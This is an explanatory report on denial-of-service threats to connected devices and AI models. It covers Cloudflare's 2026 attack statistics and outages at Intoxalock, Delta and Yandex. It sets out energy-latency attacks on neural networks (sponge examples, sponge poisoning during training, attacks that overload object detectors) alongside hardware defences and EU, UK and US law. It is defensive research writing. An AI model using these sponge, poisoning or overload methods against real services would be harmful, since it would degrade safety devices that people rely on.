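Cloudflare blocked 935 attacks above 1 Tbps in the first half of 2026 and 251 in the third quarter, after authorities disrupted four large botnets in March. Smaller attacks became more common, and the total number of network-layer attacks rose from 13.2 million in the second quarter to 18.2 million in the third, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). Only about one attack in 25,000 exceeded 1 Tbps in the first half of the year, and nearly 97% stayed below 500 megabits per second. By Cloudflare's estimate, 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website. A small company whose devices depend on one server therefore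 has more reason to worry about an ordinary attack than a record one.

Cloudflare's figures only partly support its account of a shift in early 2026 from botnet floods to reflection and amplification. DNS attacks made up 34.3% of network-layer attacks in the first half of the year, and the quarterly figures imply that almost all of these were DNS floods, which botnets send directly. CLDAP reflection grew almost sevenfold in the second quarter, then fell to 0.05% of attacks in the third. DNS amplification more than tripled in the third quarter but accounted for only 3.43% of attacks, while other kinds of UDP flood made up 31.31%.

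Botnets descended from Mirai launch a small share of attacks but send a lot of traffic. In *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) attribute almost 2% of network-layer attacks to them. A year later, Cloudflare put their share of the bytes it blocked at 46.5%. Cloudflare links that percentage to 57.23 petabytes of Mirai traffic in August 2026, but this is only 21% of the quarter's 272.6 petabytes, so the 46.5% probably refers either to August alone or to Mirai traffic over the whole quarter.

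AI companies have become targets as well. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that HTTP attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI companies rose by as much as 347% from August to September 2025. They don't give the underlying amounts or say whether any service stopped answering. They link the rise to public concern about AI, but their only evidence is that the two coincided. In the following quarter, generative AI services were among the main targets of the largest attacks.

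### Devices that depend on a server

In March 2026, an attack on the US company Intoxalock left some drivers unable to start their cars. Intoxalock makes breathalysers that courts and licensing authorities require some drivers to install. Service centres must calibrate the devices regularly, every 25 to 30 days for some drivers in Connecticut, and the attack stopped calibrations. Connecticut Public's *CT drivers caught up in cyberattack on breathalyzer company* (2026) reports the company's estimate that 7–10% of its 6,000 customers in the state, or 420 to 600 people, would have needed a calibration during the first week. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) reports that thousands of people were unable to drive.

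It is unclear whether the Intoxalock attack was a flood. WSOC-TV's *Intoxalock cyberattack disrupts DUI devices, data remains safe* (2026) cites another station's report that the company said hackers were overloading its servers. But Intoxalock also said it had paused some systems itself as a precaution, and Semafor calls the attack "unspecified".

The company gave customers in most states a 10-day extension. A device could instead automatically extend the deadline by a few days whenever its server is unreachable, but a driver might then avoid a calibration by blocking the connection.

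An attack on Delta, a Russian alarm company, did less damage to the devices themselves. Хакер's *Оператор охранных систем Delta стал жертвой кибератаки* (2026) reports that on 26 January customers had trouble starting cars remotely, opening doors and controlling alarms, and that some couldn't get into their cars at all. ПРАЙМ's *Атака на IT-инфраструктуру Delta затронула серверы онлайн-доступа* (2026) reports Delta's statement that the alarms kept protecting the cars without an online connection. Delta did not say what kind of attack it was.

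Neither account mentions a machine-learning model, but a doorbell that sends its frames to a server has the same weakness and would lose person detection along with its remote controls.

### Inputs that soak up energy

In a paper released in 2020 and published in 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that they work because inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of energy and time. The model may still give the correct answer, but much later.

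*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) recounts tests in which energy use and delay rose about 30-fold on language models whose weights the attacker knew. It also recounts a black-box test on a commercial translation service, where a single input raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to several seconds.

Language models are especially exposed because the amount of work per request isn't fixed. Each extra token of output needs another pass through the network, and unusual text can split into more tokens than ordinary text of the same length. If the service in the earlier example ran such a model, 300 sponge requests a second would create as much work as 9,000 ordinary ones. About seven sponge requests a second would use up its spare capacity.

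An image classifier normally performs the same number of operations on every picture, but some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Zeros are common because ReLU turns every negative number into 0. A sponge image produces fewer zeros, which cancels part of the saving. If 60% of a layer's values are normally zero, the chip does 40% of the multiplications, so even an image that produces no zeros can make it do at most 2.5 times as many as usual. The attack doesn't affect chips that don't skip zeros.

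Finding such an image used to take a lot of computing. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that images with large, uniform surfaces also produce few zeros. It used this to make sponges about as effective as earlier ones in a fraction of the time. Someone might get part of the effect by holding a plain sheet in front of a camera, though the experiments used image files.

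An attacker can also train a model to use more energy and time on every input. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) trained models to be accurate while producing as few zeros as possible, which nearly eliminated the savings from skipping zeros. The attacker needs to control only a few training updates, for example in federated learning. A manufacturer that checks only accuracy could miss the change, and Cinà and colleagues found that repairing the model may be too expensive for most users.

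*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* also mentions SkipSponge, which changes the weights of a trained model. The paper's own attacks target spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses and save energy by sending none most of the time. These attacks include a universal sponge that works on many inputs.

### Too many boxes

Object detectors have another step whose running time depends on the input. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, discards the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the rest. An attacker can create thousands of small boxes that hardly overlap, so each round removes only one. For n boxes, this takes about n²/2 comparisons, or 5,000 for 100 boxes and 50 million for 10,000.

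*Overload* (2023) uses this step to slow down detectors on edge devices. It argues that researchers had largely overlooked the step because they tested detectors on clean images and powerful graphics processors, where it takes almost no time. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) models the clean-up time as constant up to a certain number of boxes, and above that as proportional to the square of the total number of boxes.

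The whole detector slows less at first. Suppose a doorbell's network takes 100 milliseconds per frame and the clean-up takes 1 millisecond at the threshold. Ten times as many boxes would roughly double the total, to 200 milliseconds. Thirty times as many would raise it to 1 second, and a doorbell that normally analyses 7.5 frames a second would analyse only one. *Can't Slow me Down* describes an attack called Phantom Sponge that also tries to preserve the original detections, so the output would still include the burglar's box but arrive late.

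An attacker needs none of these techniques to exploit a sensing system that uses a small model to decide when to run a larger one. The factory jamming detector that Bouferroum and colleagues built sends 8.6% of harmless windows to its second stage. An attacker who made every window look slightly suspicious would give that stage almost 12 times as much work, which could delay its response to real jamming.

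### Draining a battery

A 1 watt-hour battery stores 3,600 joules, enough for 36,000 inferences if each takes 0.1 joules. The battery would last 25 days at one inference a minute, but only 10 hours at one a second. A real device also spends energy on its sensor and radio, so both lifetimes are upper limits.

For a device like this, triggering the model more often drains the battery far faster than feeding it a sponge example. An image that increased the energy per inference 2.5 times would shorten the battery life from 25 days to 10. Constant movement in front of a motion-activated camera could make the model run once a second, which would drain the battery in 10 hours. But the attacker would have to keep something moving, or return whenever it stopped. Sponge poisoning avoids that effort because it affects every input. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*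 (2023) studies this attack on devices, noting that earlier work hadn't addressed their limited energy and computing power.

### Filtering before the last link

A filter has to remove flood traffic before it reaches the connection it would fill. Information Age's *Hackers hijack Aussie home devices in massive attack* describes a flood of more than 600 gigabits per second against VentraIP, an Australian web-hosting company, much of it from hijacked devices in Australian homes. The flood took two of the company's upstream network providers offline and filled its direct links to other networks, so a filter on VentraIP's own servers could not have kept the websites they hosted reachable.

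Large protection companies spread the traffic over many sites. Cloudflare has more than 330 sites, with a total capacity of 500 terabits per second. If the record flood had been divided evenly among them, each would have received about 0.095 terabits per second. The filters also have to work automatically, because a 35-second attack ends before anyone can respond to an alert.

A request flood is harder to filter. In the earlier example, the service can answer every real request only if the filter removes at least 97.8% of the false ones. If the filter removed 90%, the service could answer only 59% of requests. The service could require each doorbell to sign its requests with a secret key and reject any without a valid signature before running the model, but hijacked doorbells would still pass the check. An outside filtering company usually has to decrypt web requests to examine them, so it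 could see the doorbell's frames unless the doorbell had encrypted them separately.

### Limits on rate and time

A limit on requests per device stops one machine from using up the whole service, but it does less against a botnet. If 100,000 devices share the 9,000 false requests a second, each sends one about every 11 seconds, which may be no more often than a busy doorbell does.

Time limits protect against both queues and sponges. A server can discard a request that has waited too long to be useful and stop a language model after a fixed amount of output. A detector can cap the number of boxes it passes to the clean-up step, but the cap may remove the burglar's box if the false boxes have higher confidence scores. *Can't Slow me Down* instead trains detectors to resist latency attacks.

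The designer of a battery-powered camera faces a similar choice. If the designer limits it to 1,440 inferences a day, an average of one a minute, an attacker who triggers it every second will use them up in 24 minutes. The camera then misses anyone who comes later that day. Requiring at least 10 seconds between inferences avoids such a long gap and guarantees 100 hours of inference from the same battery, but the camera may miss a visitor who passes within those 10 seconds.

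### A smaller model at home

A device that can't reach its server can fall back on a smaller local model, as it can when a jammer cuts the radio link. The device needs a short deadline for switching, because if it keeps waiting for an overloaded server, the local model may start only after the visitor has left.

Many smart homes have no such fallback. In October 2026, drone strikes on three Yandex data centres in Russia left people unable to control undamaged smart devices. Подмосковье сегодня's *Умный дом и сбои* quotes technology specialist Ilya Ilyinsky, who explains that even a voice command for a light passes through a data centre. He says manufacturers chose this design because devices without their own computing power are cheaper to make and cloud services bring in subscriptions. He recommends checking that heating, locks and cameras work without the internet, at least by a button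 or from a phone on the local network.

The smaller local model is usually less accurate than the one on the server, and an attacker may be able to copy it from another unit of the same product. An attacker who has prepared a pattern designed to fool the local model could first flood the server to make the doorbell rely on that model.

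## Which protections suit small devices, and who must provide them?

A doorbell's processor largely determines whether an attacker can copy the model that runs on the device. The manufacturer has to choose a chip with the right protections, because neither the owner nor a software update can add them after the sale. The choice depends on how much memory and power the device can spare and how much the manufacturer can spend.

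### What fits on a small chip

The power and price figures in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Device | Working memory | Power in use | Price of the chip or board | Protections that usually fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller in a sensor or wearable | Hundreds of kilobytes | Tens of milliwatts | A few dollars | Secure boot, read-out protection, encrypted messages and signed updates, with isolation on some chips |
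| Processor in a camera or doorbell | Tens to hundreds of megabytes | About a watt | Several dollars or more | All of these, full TLS, and isolation of a small model |
| Home or factory gateway | A gigabyte or more | Several watts | Tens of dollars or more | All of these, plus traffic inspection and network separation |

On a microcontroller, the model and its protections must fit in the same memory and storage. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a chip with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage. A model that recognises spoken keywords leaves about 102 KB of memory and 312 KB of storage free. A common TLS library for small devices takes between 45 and 300 KB, depending on its features, and the network software it needs takes about 40 KB more. With both installed, the smallest version of the library fits in the remaining storage, but the largest doesn't.

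Simpler protections take much less room. Code for AES, a standard encryption method, can fit in less than 1 KB and encrypt a message in microseconds. A system for signed updates takes about 55 KB, including its network software. A sensor's manufacturer can therefore usually include encryption and signed updates, but may have to drop some features or choose a smaller model.

### A key in hardware

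Several protections depend on a key that the device's ordinary software can't change and, if the key is secret, can't read. The manufacturer burns it into the processor or puts it in a separate security chip.

Secure boot uses a public key, which doesn't have to be secret. When the device starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. If someone has altered the stored software, the signature no longer matches and the device doesn't run it.

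Secure boot stops an attacker from permanently installing a false model or, as on the Wyze camera, false settings, if its checks cover both. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, and a botnet can still infect the device through a flaw in software that the manufacturer has signed.

Huckelberry and colleagues report that secure boot is readily available on ordinary microcontrollers and does not add substantial overhead. Managing keys securely across many kinds of hardware is harder, according to Sen and Dasgupta.

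Encrypting a device's storage makes the data unreadable to a thief who removes the memory chip. The secret key must be kept out of that memory, unlike the one the thieves found in the Flock camera, and ideally each device has a different key. Encryption doesn't stop a hijacker who controls the running device, because the device has to decrypt the model to use it.

In *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a microcontroller took 19 milliseconds for 5 KB and 77 milliseconds for 39.5 KB to check the software and decrypt the protected part of a model, or about 1.7 milliseconds for each extra kilobyte. At that rate, a 1 MB model would take under two seconds, and the device would normally do this once per session.

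Many microcontrollers also have read-out protection, a setting that stops debug connections from reading the stored software. It costs almost nothing, but what it protects varies by chip. Huckelberry and colleagues note that on some of the smallest chips it doesn't cover working memory, and that a related setting protects only 4 KB of storage from being overwritten. A manufacturer that relies on such settings has to check what they do on its exact chip.

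### Isolating the model

A trusted execution environment protects the model while it runs. TrustZone, a common version on Arm processors, divides the chip into a secure world and a normal world. The hardware stops programs in the normal world from reading secure memory, and they can call secure programs only through fixed entry points.

Secure memory is often too small for a whole model. The microcontroller that Kiri and colleagues used has 192 KB of normal memory and 64 KB of secure memory, and their image classifier takes up about 76 KB. If the model is in the secure world, the software that runs it must be there too, and a bug in that software could expose everything else there, such as the device's keys.

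Their solution is to run the model in normal memory while a small secure program temporarily keeps other programs out. The secure program decrypts the model into a protected region, then opens the region when an inference starts and stops other programs from interrupting. It locks the region again when the inference ends. This reduced the code in the secure world from 34,865 lines to 1,523.

The isolation added only 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to an inference of about 1.16 seconds. But nothing can interrupt the model while it runs, so the chip can't respond to other events, such as a radio message, for more than a second. The test encrypted only the model's last three layers, about half of its data. A thief could still copy the rest, although the method allows a manufacturer to encrypt the whole model.

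The secure program can also limit the number of inferences, which makes it harder to copy a model by querying it. This could help with a medical sensor that takes a few readings a day. It would do little for a doorbell that runs 7.5 inferences a second, because an attacker could make 1,000 queries in just over two minutes of normal use, and that many is often enough to find an input that fools a classifier.

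### Isolation on a faster processor

On larger devices, the main drawback of isolation is reduced speed, because the secure world usually can't use the graphics processor safely. *TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tested an image classifier on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a board considerably more powerful than a typical doorbell.

| How the model ran | Time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
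| On the graphics processor, without isolation | 1.02 s | 97.29% |
| In the secure world | 4.43 s | 97.29% |
| In the secure world, using instructions that process four numbers at once | 1.80 s | 97.29% |
| The same, with a compressed model | 1.08 s | 96.48% |

The compressed model needed about 22 MB of secure memory at its peak. Wilson and colleagues conclude that isolation can match the speed of the graphics processor, but more than a second per image is slow even without isolation. A doorbell that analyses 7.5 frames a second has 133 milliseconds for each. Compression also reduced accuracy more on a harder test with 1,000 types of object, from 79.72% to 76.44%.

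The protection may also have a gap, because the device's ordinary software loads the weights into shared memory before the secure program uses them. Wilson and colleagues describe these weights as "encoded", which may mean only that they are compressed. Unless they are also encrypted, a hijacker could copy them from the shared memory.

Another approach scrambles the model so that the graphics processor can run it without revealing the weights. *Amulet* (2025) reports that this takes 2.8–4.8 times as long as running the original. Running a whole unmodified model in the secure world was about as slow, taking 4.3 times as long in the other test.

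Isolating a model makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still show the camera a printed pattern. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison of attacks on an image classifier, adversarial perturbations succeeded 99.4% of the time with access to the model's internals and 60% without it. The success rate of attacks that flip bits in the weights fell from 100% to 0%. The comparison assumes that isolation works perfectly, so these figures show the most protection it could provide.

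### Proving what a device runs

Remote attestation lets a server check a device's software. The server sends the device a random number. A protected program on the device computes a digest of the installed software and model, then signs the digest and the random number with a key that ordinary software can't read. The server checks the signature and compares the digest with the one it expects. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

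A manufacturer could use attestation to keep altered doorbells and simulated phones out of federated learning, which would make poisoning harder. But attestation shows only what software is installed, so malware that changes a running program after the check can still send false updates.

Kiri and colleagues also have the secure program sign each result together with a record of the software and model that produced it. Anyone relying on the result can then tell, without seeing the picture, if a hijacker has changed "person" to "nobody". The hijacker can still delete the message. The signature also doesn't prove that the scene was real, so a photograph held in front of the lens would still produce a valid signature.

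Each signature took 230 milliseconds, which made each inference take about 20% longer. If the chip draws the same power while signing, a battery that lasts 36,000 inferences would last about 30,000 signed ones. A device could save energy by signing only important results, such as the detection of a person, but a hijacker could then hide a burglar by sending a false, unsigned report that no one is there.

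Attestation needs a server that stores the correct digest for every version of every product. Someone has to pay for that server for as long as the devices are in use.

### Separate networks

Owners can protect a device without changing it by putting it on a separate network. Many routers offer one, such as a guest network, and can block connections between it and the rest of the home. If a hijacked TV box is on one network and the doorbell is on another, the attacker can't use the TV box to guess the doorbell's password or redirect its traffic. A factory can also separate its sensors from its office computers and allow only the connections that the machines need.

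A guest network limits how far an attack spreads but doesn't stop the first infection. An infected TV box can still flood a server on the internet, and a visitor's phone running proxy software can still reach other devices on the guest network unless the router also isolates them from each other. A guest network also has no effect on jamming, side channels or patterns placed in front of a camera.

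Network separation uses none of the device's memory or battery power, so it is especially useful for old products that no longer get updates. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since a phone on the main network may be unable to find a speaker on the other. Few owners will set this up themselves, so it would protect more homes if router manufacturers and internet providers made it the default.

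Sen and Dasgupta similarly recommend light protections on sensors and heavier ones on gateways. This is practical in a factory, where one company runs everything. But in a home, the sensor, the gateway and the cloud service may come from three companies, none of which is responsible for the whole system.

### How well have researchers tested these protections?

In their May 2026 review of on-device inference, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on preventing theft. They say in the introduction that they reviewed 71 papers, but their table of selected papers adds up to 61, of which 17 present attacks and 44 present defences.

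| What the defence mainly protects against | Papers |
|---|---|
| Theft of the model | 27 |
| Loss of private data | 10 |
| Tampering | 3 |
| Physical attacks | 3 |
| Adversarial attacks | 0 |
| Attacks on availability | 0 |

There is a large literature on adversarial training, but the review searched for work on devices, so it would leave out a paper that tested the method on an ordinary computer. The two zeros therefore suggest that little of this research has tested whether such defences work on small devices. Only two of the 44 papers were specifically about models on microcontrollers.

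Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that numerous studies have found ways around isolation. Some attackers use side channels, such as the timing of a cache that secure and ordinary programs share. Others use the hardware signals that interrupt a running program. TrustZone also leaves its memory unencrypted, so someone with physical access to the device may be able to read data from a separate memory chip. One defence in the review encrypts that memory and decrypts the data only inside the main chip.

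Splitting a model to save secure memory creates another weakness. An attacker can see the layers outside the secure world and may be able to reconstruct the hidden ones using a similar public model. Researchers have also recovered the layout of neural networks on mobile graphics processors by timing each operation, with 97.2% accuracy even when the developers had hidden the operations' names.

Attackers can often misuse a model without breaking the protection around its weights. One tool reused the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular phone apps (83%) by running them through the apps' own code. Encryption and disguised code didn't prevent this. In another study, researchers compromised 82% of 320 apps by changing the code that prepares each image for the model. Protecting a doorbell's detector therefore means protecting everything from the camera to the alert, which takes more secure memory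 than protecting the detector alone.

The newer designs also do not cover some attacks that matter for a device on an outside wall. Kiri and colleagues exclude side channels, fault injection and denial of service, and Wilson and colleagues exclude side channels. A manufacturer worried about a well-equipped thief would have to add defences such as masking or shuffling, and nobody has measured the overhead of the combination on these two boards.

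### Why cheap devices go without

Secure boot is widely available and costs little, so technical limits explain only part of the problem. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) opens with two broader reasons: many products have vulnerabilities and get updates irregularly, and buyers don't have enough information to choose secure ones.

Two doorbells in a shop can look the same even if only one has secure boot. Both boxes may be labelled "encrypted" with no mention of where the key is stored. If buyers can't tell the difference, the manufacturer that spent more on security can't easily charge more, and the cheaper product sells better.

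A botnet usually harms people who have no connection to the owners of the hijacked devices. A TV box in someone's living room can keep playing video while it floods a web-hosting company with traffic. The owner may notice nothing and has no reason to return the box, so the manufacturer loses nothing. The hosting company is harmed, but it didn't choose the TV box and can't make the manufacturer fix it.

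Model theft is different because the manufacturer is the victim, which may be one reason so much research on protecting devices is about theft. A company that invests in isolation to protect a camera's detection model may still neglect the passwords and updates that would keep the camera out of a botnet.

The third problem is that a manufacturer is paid once but has to keep fixing the product for years. A doorbell or thermostat can outlast the support period a shop lists for it. Secure boot can make matters worse after support ends. If the device accepts only software signed by the manufacturer, neither its owner nor a volunteer can install a fix.

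### What European law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to change these incentives by making security a condition of selling connected products in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its requirements still don't apply as of December 2026.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The first report is due within 24 hours. Manufacturers report through a single online platform, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act's other obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by the law firm Jones Day.

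The reporting duty also covers products that were already on sale. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adds that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but doesn't require the manufacturer to search its old products for problems. The duty to handle vulnerabilities, however, lasts only for the support period. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is therefore too broad when it says that manufacturers are responsible for a product's "full operational lifecycle".

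A doorbell that reaches the market before 11 December 2027 will generally be exempt from the remaining requirements unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. Its manufacturer would have to report an attack on it but might not have to fix the flaw that allowed it. The same will be true of millions of existing devices until their owners replace them.

From that date, new products will need a level of security appropriate to their risks, according to SpringLex's online copy of the law, *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024). The Act is meant to be neutral about technology, so it sets aims and lets manufacturers choose how to meet them. Smart locks, baby monitors and alarm systems face a stricter assessment before sale because their failure can do more harm.

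Until then, the EU's rules for radio equipment fill part of the gap. Since 1 August 2025, they have required many internet-connected wireless products to avoid harming networks and to protect personal data. Products that handle money must also protect against fraud.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's product security regime took effect on 29 April 2024 with a shorter list of requirements. As introduced, it banned default passwords that are the same on every unit or easy to guess. It also required manufacturers to publish a way to report vulnerabilities and to state the minimum period for which they would provide security updates.

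The password rule addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited, and the published support period lets buyers compare devices. But the regime set no minimum length for that period and didn't require secure boot or isolation. It would also have done little to protect the TV boxes that KimWolf infected, which accepted commands without a password.

The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures for consumer devices. The Federal Communications Commission created a security label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidance on what a secure device should be able to do. A label can help buyers who look for it, but companies that sell the cheapest unbranded TV boxes have little reason to apply for one.

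### Does the law cover the model?

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a model at least as part of a product's software. It can also cover a model on a server, because the Act includes remote processing if the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Processing on a manufacturer's server that a doorbell needs to recognise people would seem to qualify, but an independent cloud service that the owner connects to the doorbell would not.

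The Act is more explicit about models in products that EU law classes as high-risk AI systems. According to SpringLex (2024), manufacturers of these systems should consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. High-risk systems include some used for biometric identification and some that perform a safety function. A doorbell that only detects people would probably not be classed as high-risk.

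Meeting the Act's requirements would also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's separate AI Act. However, Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA*, a law firm's copy of the article, shows that this doesn't extend to the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness. Even if a manufacturer of a high-risk system fully protected the model's weights, it would still have to show separately that the model works reliably.

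For other products, the general duty to provide appropriate security leaves much undecided. Stealing a detector by getting past secure boot clearly involves a flaw in the device. Someone who hides from the same detector with a patterned jacket also exploits a weakness, but the device has worked as its manufacturer designed it. It is unclear whether the manufacturer would have to report this weakness as a vulnerability within 24 hours. The radio rules and the original UK requirements deal with networks, personal data, passwords and updates, and do not specifically cover a model that gives the wrong answer.
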